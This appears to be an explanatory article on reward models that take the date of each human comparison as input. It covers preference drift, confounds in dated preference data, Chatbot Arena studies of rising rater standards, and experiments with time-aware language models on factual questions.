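# Date-conditioned reward models and how to test them on later preferences

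## What a date-conditioned reward model is

A reward model is a program that scores an AI assistant's answers. Developers train it on human judgments of which of two answers to a prompt is better, then use its scores to train the assistant. The usual reward model treats all those judgments as if people had made them at the same time, even when the developer gathered them over months or years. A date-conditioned reward model takes a date as input along with the text, so it can give the same answer one score for 2023 and another for 2026.

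Developers of a date-conditioned reward model have to give it the date of each judgment in a form it can use, and test it on judgments from periods later than any in its training data. They need this test because a model could fit every past period well without learning anything about how preferences will change.

There is little direct evidence on date-conditioned reward models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first for fine-tuning language models on a fixed set of comparisons when preferences change over time, but it tested the method on simulated changes. It is also unclear how much real preferences between answers change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters on a public comparison site became more willing to reject both answers from a pair of unchanged models, while their choices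 between the two showed no trend in 2024. Most of what researchers know about giving dates to a model comes from language models trained on timestamped text, and applying it to reward models is an inference.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is one human judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback gives a typical example. The prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff", and the annotator picks the answer about scattering.

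For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had a team of 40 contractors rank the outputs of language models on about 33,000 training prompts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three judgments that agreed most and threw out pairs on which even those three were far apart. They also left ties out of reward-model training. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes reducing a graded scale to one chosen and one rejected answer as common practice.

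Developers receive comparisons over time. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers them in weekly batches for six weeks, and some applications also keep collecting users' choices during everyday use. A single record can have several dates. Wang and colleagues drew their prompts from two collections of user conversations, which ended in April 2023 and April 2024, and generated the answers with models that were popular in August 2024, when annotation began. The date that matters for preferences is the collection date, the day a person made the comparison.

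To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, the backbone, and add a single linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

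Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if she picks the other. Training tries to reduce the average penalty over all comparisons, which is called the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

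Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt has meaning. Researchers therefore usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, counting ties as half.

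To train the assistant, developers have it write answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people compared. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The assistant also learns whatever is outdated in the reward model.

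Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the assistant than under the model before this training.

### The date that the formula leaves out

The reward $r(x, y)$ has no time input, so the model treats preferences as stationary, meaning that the probability of choosing one answer over another does not change over time.

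Preference drift is a change over time in which answer people prefer, when the prompt and the answers stay the same. For example, people who use assistants every day may increasingly dislike long, hedging answers to simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues already listed among their model's faults. In an invented case, 100 people each year compare two answers to "Can I freeze cooked rice?" One answer spends three paragraphs on caveats, and the other says yes and explains how in two sentences. The long answer is preferred by 70 people in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 30 in 2025.

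A date-blind model, which gets the comparisons without their dates, has 300 votes on one pair, 150 for each answer. The best it can do is give both answers the same score and predict 50%, which is right for 2024 and wrong for the other two years. Without dates, a steady change in preference looks the same as 300 coin tosses. Son and colleagues write that changes in preference "appear as label noise". The prediction also depends on how much data the developer bought in each year. With 800 comparisons from 2023 and 100 from each later year, the same yearly shares would pool to 64% in favour of the long answer, even though most people had turned against it by the last year.

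Other authors object to the assumption on broader grounds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that the same learning method, applied to one person at two different times, may return two different reward functions. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways human preferences break the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which is supposed to justify putting preferences on a single numerical scale. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system built to follow its users' historical preferences closely will become less aligned with those users as norms and conditions change.

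Still, opposite verdicts are often just noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder cases. Some had changed how they weighed the patients' features, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. If people reverse themselves this often within two weeks, a single reversal between 2023 and 2025 proves little, and a date is informative only when many judgments move in the same direction.

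### Adding the date

The change to the formula is small. The score gets a third input, $t$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, t) - r(x, y_2, t)\big)$$

Son and colleagues use this form, which statisticians call the dynamic Bradley-Terry model. But they estimate only the scores for the present, by giving older comparisons less weight, so their trained model never takes a date as input. When a date-conditioned model is trained, $t$ is the date each comparison was collected. After training, the user must supply a scoring date for each answer the model scores.

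In the rice example, the gap between the long answer and the short one can now be 0.85 for 2023, zero for 2024 and −0.85 for 2025, which reproduces the shares of 70%, 50% and 30%. Average loss falls only modestly, from 0.69 to 0.64, even though the majority has reversed, because individual choices remain hard to predict in any year, even given the date.

Both answers in a comparison have the same date $t$, so anything the date adds equally to both scores cancels out. If people become harder to please and mark every answer down by the same amount, $t$ has no effect on the predictions. The date helps only when it changes the gap between the two scores, for instance if each extra paragraph of caveats lowers a score more in 2025 than in 2023.

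Ideally, a date-conditioned reward model would learn that raters' preference for hedging has weakened in general, and apply this to prompts that nobody compared in 2025. It could also keep using old comparisons for preferences that have not changed. For example, people presumably preferred correct instructions for freezing rice in 2023 too, and a developer who discards the 2023 data because raters then favored caveats loses that information as well. No one has yet shown that a reward model given real collection dates separates the preferences that changed from those that did not.

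### Scoring dates after the training data end

A developer mostly needs scores for the present or the near future, but the training data always end earlier. Let $T$ be the last training period, here 2025, and let the scoring date be 2026. A model could handle the later date in at least three ways.

It could average over the past, using one score for all dates. A date-blind model has no alternative, and a date-conditioned model ends up in the same place if training never teaches it to use $t$. It could carry forward, applying the last period's preferences unchanged, so that $r(x, y, t) = r(x, y, T)$ for every later $t$. Or it could extrapolate, continuing a trend from the training periods. In the simplest case the trend is a straight line:

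$$r(x, y, t) = r(x, y, T) + (t - T)\,b(x, y)$$

where $b(x, y)$ is the yearly change in the answer's score. For the rice question, with 100 comparisons from each year, the predictions for 2026 come out as follows.

| Behaviour | Score gap, long minus short | Predicted share preferring the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the past | 0 | 50% |
| Carry-forward | −0.85 | 30% |
| Extrapolation | −1.69 | 16% |

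Extrapolation is the easiest method to get badly wrong, though it looks the most sophisticated, because tastes level off. If 28% of people still preferred the long answer in 2026, carry-forward would have been nearly right and the trend line would have missed by 12 points. Extending the same line to 2030 puts the share below 1%, which is hard to believe of any preference about length. When preferences have not really moved, averaging gives the steadiest estimate because it uses the data from every year.

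Carry-forward and extrapolation both give the short answer the higher score here, so they would be right on exactly the same comparisons and have the same accuracy. They differ in their predicted probabilities, and finding out which are closer to the actual preference rates requires comparisons from 2026.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both keeping up with current values and anticipating later ones, though not with date-conditioned reward models. They trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for the people of those times. They then trained assistants on the stand-ins' preferences, century by century. One test measured how closely an assistant matched the values of the current century, and another also measured how closely it matched those of later centuries. Some assistants were trained by extrapolation,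 which projected how the label on each pair of answers would continue to change and used the projected labels for training. On the test that included later centuries, extrapolation did better than retraining on the latest preferences when training used a reward model, with a best score of 29.5 against 23.3. With DPO it did slightly worse, 31.3 against 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and found that their stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

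## Checking that preferences drifted and that the dates can be trusted

Giving a reward model the date is worthwhile only if preferences really drifted and the recorded date is when the comparisons were collected. Both are hard to check because developers also change how they collect comparisons from month to month. A model given the date will use it to predict any change in the labels, whatever the cause.

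### What else changes with the calendar

The mix of people rating answers can also change over time. The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It had received about 300,000 visitors by February 2026. That month, in *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site that year through a national digital skills course, so students could soon outnumber all its other voters.

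The instructions given to annotators also change, at least in paid collection. Lambert describes the first weeks of a contract as a period of calibration, and developers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a developer tells annotators in the third week to mark down hedging, the comparisons made before and after that instruction will differ even if nobody's preferences have changed.

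The prompts and the answers also change over time. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared conversations from June to August 2024 with conversations from April to July 2025, all from Chatbot Arena, a large public site for comparing models. Among English conversations, the share about mathematics and coding fell from 25% to 17%, while requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19%. The average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. Developers also rebuild their interfaces. Lambert notes that researchers have hardly studied how small interface changes affect users, and gives the example of people thinking a reasoning model was less intelligent because it replied too fast.

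A reward model receives the prompts and answers as input. It usually has no information about who judged them, what instructions the judges followed or what screen they used, so the date becomes a proxy for all three.

Take the question about freezing rice again, with invented numbers. Engineers prefer the long answer 40% of the time and students 70% of the time, and neither group ever changes its mind. Only the mix of raters changes:

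| Year | Engineers among raters | Students among raters | Share preferring the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| 2025 | 20% | 80% | 64% |

A date-conditioned model would fit a score gap of −0.16 for 2024 and 0.58 for 2025, as if people had come to prefer long answers. If it extended this trend linearly to 2026, it would predict that 79% prefer the long answer, a higher share than in either group. If the assistant's users are engineers, the correct figure is still 40%. The model could have fitted both years without the date if it had the rater's group as an input.

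### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues dealt with many of these problems in their study of Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The public log records the time of every vote. Chen and colleagues kept 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen, meaning either dated versions that the vendor had promised not to change or models with published, fixed weights. They excluded 23 model names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to a changing model. They then estimated the trend within each of 2,231 pairs of models, so that the arrival of better models on the site could not produce a trend by itself.

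The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers. Across the whole site, the "both are bad" share rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models improved while the judges became harder to please.

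When voters did choose an answer, they chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and in 2024 this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months. In 2023, the share fell during the first months of the record, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Few people voted in those early months and the site had few models, so the fall may mean little, but the evidence for stable choices covers only 2024.

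Changes in who was voting do not explain the rise in rejections. The log contains an identifier derived from each voter's network address, so each identifier tracks a device or network rather than a person. Among the 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rose slowly with experience.

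Harder prompts could also have produced more rejections. The log has no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical questions. After they controlled for language, code and mathematics, and seven difficulty tags, the trend was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30. Prompts that recur often would be the best test. The estimate for those was 1.61, but there were too few votes to rule out a trend of zero.

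Vendors can also change how they serve a frozen model, for instance by limiting the length of its answers. For pairs of models whose answer length stayed stable, the trend was 1.16 points a month. The site's developers changed the voting page 56 times. Between changes, the trend ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points, depending on how finely Chen and colleagues divided the periods. The size of the drift is therefore uncertain, but all 28 versions of the analysis showed a rise.

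The drift was also largely the same for all models. For each of 18 frequently judged frozen models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted them from the verdicts on pairs that did. This correction reduced the average trend in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, and the number of models with a significant rise from 17 to three. A platform can therefore measure a general change in standards on one set of frozen models and remove it from the verdicts on other models.

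### What this means for models trained on comparisons

Chen and colleagues found that absolute verdicts, or judgments of whether an answer is good enough, drifted. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out when they are compared, so a reward model trained only on choices between two answers would gain nothing from using dates to account for this drift. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes might gain a good deal.

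The drift can still affect comparisons through the way developers score votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare assistants trained by AI agents, and counted a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model always gets two-thirds of the votes that favour one answer, but those votes fall from 65% to 50% of the total. Its average score falls from 61% to 58%. A date-conditioned model trained on those scores would learn that the two models are converging, even though people have only become more willing to reject both. Leaving out ties and rejections avoids this problem, but rising standards may also change which comparisons produce a winner.

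### Changes in taste that cancel out

Some preferences may have changed in 2024 even though the overall trend was flat. Suppose the stronger model writes longer and more accurate answers than its rival. Its score advantage is 0.7 at first, with 0.4 from length and 0.3 from accuracy, and it wins 67% of choices. A year later, people care less about length and more about accuracy, so length contributes 0.1 and accuracy 0.6. The model still wins 67%. But if two answers are equally accurate and differ in length by the same amount as before, the longer one now wins 52% of choices instead of 60%. A reward model has to reflect this change because it scores individual answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share can hide opposite changes in different pairs. They could not examine which features people were responding to because they did not have the text of the answers.

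Researchers who have the text of the answers can estimate how much weight people put on each feature in each period. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, published a suitable method. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the regression that rates the models. Its 2024 weights were 0.249 for length and 0.024 for headers. A later analysis from the same site, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives 0.238 and 0.029. The figures are close, but the later regression also included emoji and emotional tone, which changes what the other weights mean.

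Huang and colleagues used the same method in two rounds of voting in October 2026, and their results show why such gaps should be interpreted cautiously. Between the first round and the second, the weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. Tastes are unlikely to have changed so much within weeks, and the intervals around the estimates are wide. The weight on lists was 0.29 and then 0.22, against 0.03 on Chatbot Arena in 2024, and here both intervals exclude the older value. A growing taste for lists could explain the difference, but so could the choice of voters, who included visitors to an AI conference, or of assistants, almost all of which came from one base model. The two sets of weights are also not quite in the same units, because Huang and colleagues measured each feature relative to how much it varied in their own comparisons.

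The French site offers a longer record. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes for one answer over the other. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with vocabulary more varied by the same amount had 17% higher odds. Both estimates control for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. The researchers resampled the votes by week to check that these results were robust, but did not estimate whether the features' weights changed over time.

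Their other results show how a change in the mix of comparisons could look like a change in taste. When they considered formatting alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% after a single question and by 7% in longer conversations. If users ask more follow-up questions, the average weight on bold will fall. Extra length raised the odds by 45% among short answers and by 6% among long ones. If voters on Chatbot Arena behave similarly, the growth in answer length between 2024 and 2025 would by itself have lowered the average weight on length.

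Scientific reviewing offers a clearer case of people changing the weight they give to a feature. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) studied 124,615 reviews of 32,638 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and measured how strongly long, non-technical words in a paper's abstract were associated with a higher score. The weight on such words fell from +0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025. The papers had changed as well, since language models had made elaborate prose easy to produce. Zheng therefore compared the reviewers with a frozen rater, a set of 81,850 reviews written by one family of language models in early 2025, using a single prompt, for papers from the same years. The frozen rater's weight barely changed, going from +0.080 to +0.082.

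Zheng attributes the difference to the human reviewers. The same analysis of forty lists of random words showed no comparable fall, and the weight reviewers gave to varied sentence length held steady. The frozen rater's total scores still agreed with human scores about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other, in Zheng's judgment, so overall agreement would not have revealed that reviewers had stopped rewarding long words.

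The comparison removes only changes in the papers that affect human and language-model scores alike. If papers with elaborate abstracts became worse in ways that affected reviewers' scores but not the language model's, the human weight would fall without any change in taste. Zheng's data are scores given to papers, not choices between AI answers. A developer could still apply the method to such choices by scoring the answers from every period with one unchanged reward model and checking whether the weights that explain people's choices move away from the weights that explain the model's scores.

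### Public comparisons with dates

Three public sources cover enough time to be useful for such tests.

| Source | Period | Can researchers follow a voter? | Text of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena vote log, used by Chen and colleagues | April 2023 to August 2024 | Yes, by network address | No |
| Chatbot Arena conversations, used by Caoui | June to August 2024, and April to July 2025 | Only within a session in the 2025 part | Yes |
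| compar:IA release of July 2026, used by Zilinskas and colleagues | From October 2024 | No | Yes |

None of these datasets is enough for every purpose. The vote log allows tests on returning voters but not on features of answers. Caoui's conversations allow tests on features of answers but not on returning voters, and they cover only two periods, which is too few to tell a steady trend from a single jump. The compar:IA release has the longest continuous record with text, but Termignon and colleagues state that its licence forbids training on answers from proprietary models and from some open ones. A developer could use those answers only to test a date-conditioned model.

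Short-term changes can be meaningless even when timestamps are exact. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, reports bursts of voting whenever new models or rankings appeared. In the last week of the log that Chen and colleagues used, traffic rose by almost a third and rejections jumped. Without that week, the trend falls from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month. Grouping dates by month or quarter would make a model less likely to learn such bursts.

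A timestamp may also belong to the wrong event. A dataset built from votes on forum comments, for example, may record when someone wrote each comment but not when readers voted on it. On compar:IA, 11% of the conversations that Zilinskas and colleagues studied continued after the vote, so the researchers had to reconstruct the text the voter had seen. Zheng found a worse mismatch in the public collection of ICLR abstracts, which contained the latest version of each abstract, often not the one reviewers had read. In a sample, authors had changed 12% of the abstracts from 2018 and 72% of those from 2021. With the original abstracts restored, the fall in reviewers' weight on long words was slightly steeper.

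### Four checks, in order

A developer who collects new comparisons can avoid most of these problems, and should start with anchor items. These are prompts with two saved answers each, which raters judge again in every collection period. Chen and colleagues suggest them as a stricter reference than frozen models, because frozen models still receive new prompts. They also suggest asking raters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, to distinguish a change in standards from a change in preference.

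Anchor pairs need many judgments. If 70 of 100 people prefer an answer in one year and 60 of 100 in the next, the difference is 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 400 people in each year and the same percentages, it is three times the standard error. With 50 anchor pairs, each judged by 100 people in each period, the average change across the pairs has a standard error of about one percentage point.

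If verdicts on the anchors change, the next step is to ask some of the earlier raters to judge them again. If they give the same verdicts as before while new raters differ, the change comes from the pool of raters, not from people's tastes. Some reversals are only noise, so only a shift in one direction suggests drift. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. In the 29 comparisons where their first preference was slight, they preferred the same answer 17 times. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar answers are to one another, took two useful precautions. It repeated pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order, and it included pairs of identical answers to check that raters were paying attention.

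The third check uses fixed pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as the same text with and without bold. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment like this, which holds the content fixed, can separate a preference for formatting from a preference for the quality that often comes with it. Repeating the experiment each year would directly measure how taste for the tested feature changed, even if the prompts and models on a public site also changed.

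Finally, the developer should log every change of instructions, interface and vendor, with its date. When the instructions change, some raters can judge the anchors under the old version while others judge them under the new one in the same week. Any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the instructions. The developer can then give the reward model the instruction version as a separate input, so it doesn't have to learn the instructions' effect from the date.

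## What language models trained with dates have shown

Researchers have mostly tested dated language models on factual questions, such as who holds an office or which club a footballer plays for. In the standard reference, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) at Google Research trained the same language model with and without the year of each text and tested it on later years.

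### The averaging problem

Language model training usually discards the date of each article. In ten years of sports news, some articles have LeBron James playing for the Cavaliers and others have him playing for the Lakers. Without dates, a model has to divide its probability between the two teams and has little confidence in either. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging. A date-blind reward model averages the votes on freezing rice in the same way.

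They addressed this by putting the year in front of the text. They trained T5, a Google language model, to fill gaps in news sentences with a name or a date removed. An ordinary model learns $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the missing words $y$ given the rest of the sentence $x$, while the dated model learns $P(y \mid x, t)$, where $t$ is the year of publication. The year is a short string such as "year: 2014", so the model's architecture doesn't change.

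The news collection, CustomNews, had a million articles for each year from 2010 to 2020. Dhingra and colleagues trained on 2010 to 2018, kept 2019 and 2020 for testing, and compared three versions:

- *Uniform* received all the training articles in shuffled order, without dates.
- *Yearly* consisted of nine separate models, one for each training year. The 2018 model answered every question about a later year.
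- *Temporal* was a single model that received the same articles as Uniform, with the year in front.

Each model had about 740 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps, so Yearly cost nine times as much as either of the others.

The researchers built a second test, TempLAMA, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 50,310 questions about facts that change over time. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. During training, the models saw one TempLAMA question for every thousand news sentences, to learn the format. None of those questions concerned anyone who appeared in the test, so the models had to get the tested facts from the news or from T5's original training.

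The first four columns of results below are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The last two are perplexities on the news test, where lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely words.

| Version | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
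|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Yearly | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Temporal | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

Yearly had the lowest perplexity on news from the years it was trained on and the highest on news from later years, at 23.30. Its 2018 model had the most recent articles but only a ninth of the data. A developer who trains a reward model only on the latest quarter's comparisons also risks having too little data. Temporal could learn from all nine years and still distinguish between them.

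The prefix added a modest 1.5 points on news from the training years and 1.7 on later news. Temporal's score fell almost as much as Uniform's on later news, by 2.6 points against 2.8. On TempLAMA, averaged over all years, the smallest T5 model scored about the same with the prefix (20.5) as without it (20.7), but the prefix added 1.6 points to the 740-million-parameter model and 2.1 to one with 11 billion. When the researchers extended the training period back to 2004, the prefix's advantage on later news shrank to 1.4 points. They concluded that a model needs to be larger to distinguish between more years.

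The results also depended on how long a fact stays true. Uniform did better than the single-year models on facts that held for many years, and worse on facts that held for less than five years. A date therefore helps most with answers that change quickly, and pooling the data works well for the rest.

### Better scores on later years, but no forecasts

When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, which is outside the training years, Uniform answered Janet Yellen and Temporal correctly answered Jerome Powell. Powell had taken office in February 2018, so Temporal could answer correctly by repeating its answer for the last training year, without forecasting a change.

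Across TempLAMA, Dhingra and colleagues found that none of the models predicted the facts that changed after the training period. The Temporal model scored higher on 2019 and 2020 because it still answered correctly about facts that had not changed, while the Uniform model often answered with a name that had been more prominent in earlier news. Training with dates can therefore improve a model's score on later test data even if the model does not extrapolate.

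One apparent exception among the published examples may reflect what the original T5 had learned before the experiment started. Temporal correctly placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party in 2019, the year he became its leader, but the original T5 had been trained on web text extracted in April 2019. The backbone of a reward model can leak later information in the same way.

General-purpose models show the same limit on a simpler task. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the prompt listed three successive US presidents with the years they took office, then gave the next year and left the name blank. GPT-2, its larger version GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct together got 12 of 13 answers right for elections before their training data ended, and none of five for later elections.

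### Doubt about the future

A model that cannot predict how a fact will change can still become less certain of facts that are likely to change. To test this, Dhingra and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year in the input to each year from 2019 to 2029, and recorded the probability of the 2018 answer. This probability fell in every model. In Temporal, it fell faster for questions whose answers had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for questions whose answers had stayed the same. Temporal had apparently learned which facts tend to change, even though it could not predict the new answers.

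Another test used 86 handwritten questions about the future. Each answer was a large US city or a country, so a model's uncertainty could be measured by how widely it spread its probability over a fixed list. A model should be more certain about where the Space Needle will be in 2022 than about where the NBA All-Star Game will be. Both Uniform and Temporal were most uncertain about things that change often and least about things that never change. For facts that rarely or never change, Temporal's uncertainty stayed almost level until 2022. It then began to rise even for landmarks, so the improvement lasted only a few years past the training data.

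The researchers noted that their 86 questions probably reflect their own choice of topics, and that the measure depends on both a model's ignorance and the number of plausible answers. For example, there are more countries than cities with an American football team, so a question about countries can produce a wider spread for that reason alone. The test also didn't check accuracy, because nobody yet knew the answers.

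### Adding a new year

Adding dates also reduced the training needed to update a model. Dhingra and colleagues took the models trained on 2010 to 2018 and continued training with articles from 2019. If they used only the new articles, the models forgot older facts. When they drew half the examples from 2019 and half from earlier years, Temporal needed 10,000 additional steps to match a dated model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps on all ten years. Uniform also learned the 2019 facts, but got worse on earlier years at every mixture they tried. Temporal hardly declined on earlier years until new articles made up more than 60% of the mixture. The date prefix probably keeps new facts, such as "Juventus in 2019", from overwriting old ones, such as "Real Madrid in 2012".

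The saving applies only to a developer who already has a dated model, because the updated model received more training steps than the one trained from scratch once its original training is counted. The researchers added only one new year and did not try periods shorter or longer than a year. They also noted that the models were still improving when the main training runs ended at 300,000 steps.

The order of the training data can matter more than the date, according to Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They wrote biographies of invented people whose jobs, employers and cities change between 2000 and 2024, and trained models of up to 682 million parameters. Some models received each person's records in chronological order and others in random order, with or without an opening such as "In 2010". Then they counted the training steps needed to overwrite one fact. These are the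 results for the largest models:

| Training records | Chronological order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| With the year | 54 steps | 87.5 steps |
| Without the year | 49 steps | 118 steps |

When the training data was in random order, as it was for Dhingra and colleagues, dated models needed fewer update steps than undated ones. The comparison is not exact, because only the dated models were given a year with the facts they had to learn. Training in chronological order reduced the number of steps further, but those models gave good answers only about the last years they were trained on. Zhao and Zhu then tried shuffling the older records and keeping the recent ones in order, using their smallest models. This took 16–44% fewer update steps than shuffling everything and still preserved the older facts.

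### When a model learns to use the date

Zhao and Zhu also derived how much a year can help. Let $I$ be the question, $Y$ the year and $V$ the answer. The lowest possible average loss without the year, minus the lowest possible loss with it, is

$$L_{\text{without year}} - L_{\text{with year}} = \mathrm{MI}(V;\, Y \mid I)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the year reveals about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a player spends half the training years at one club and half at another. The best possible prediction without the year is 50% for each club, which gives a loss of 0.69, and adding the year can reduce that loss to zero.

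How much the year helps a model depends on the other data it sees at about the same time. In chronological training, nearby records of the same person usually give the same employer, so the year adds almost nothing. Every record in the dated chronological set began with a year, but the models hardly relied on it. Comparisons also arrive in chronological order, so a reward model trained on each batch as it comes in may never learn to use the date.

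Correct answers to dated questions don't prove that a model uses the date either. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) deleted the year from 3,000 questions based on old newspaper articles. Six language models then failed between 40% and 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, so they still got more than half of those right without the date. Often the rest of the question identifies the event, or the most famous answer happens to be correct. A better test is to ask the same question with different years and check whether the answers change correctly.

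When a year does change the answer, it seems to select from answers the model has already stored. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using TempLAMA questions that the models answered correctly for at least two different years. They ran the same question with two years, then copied the model's internal state at the person's name from the first run into the second. The first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while answers for other years barely changed in likelihood.

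Niwa and colleagues then tested whether changing the year has an effect common to all people and organisations. They estimated this effect from other people and organisations and added it to the state for the one in question. This reproduced at most about a quarter of the original effect, so most of the year's effect is specific to each person or organisation. A reward model that handled dates in the same way would hold a separate record of past preferences for each kind of prompt, and it would have no record to select for a scoring date after its last training period. That would be period memorisation, but nobody has looked inside a date-conditioned reward model to check.

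A date can also influence a model when it should not. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. Each version carried the date of its text and a supposed download date, which had no bearing on the answer. When the researchers swapped the download dates, so that the older version's matched the date in the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. On a smaller set of pages, telling the models to ignore download dates barely reduced this drop. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects. A reward model built on a weaker backbone might likewise favour an answer because it mentions the scoring year.

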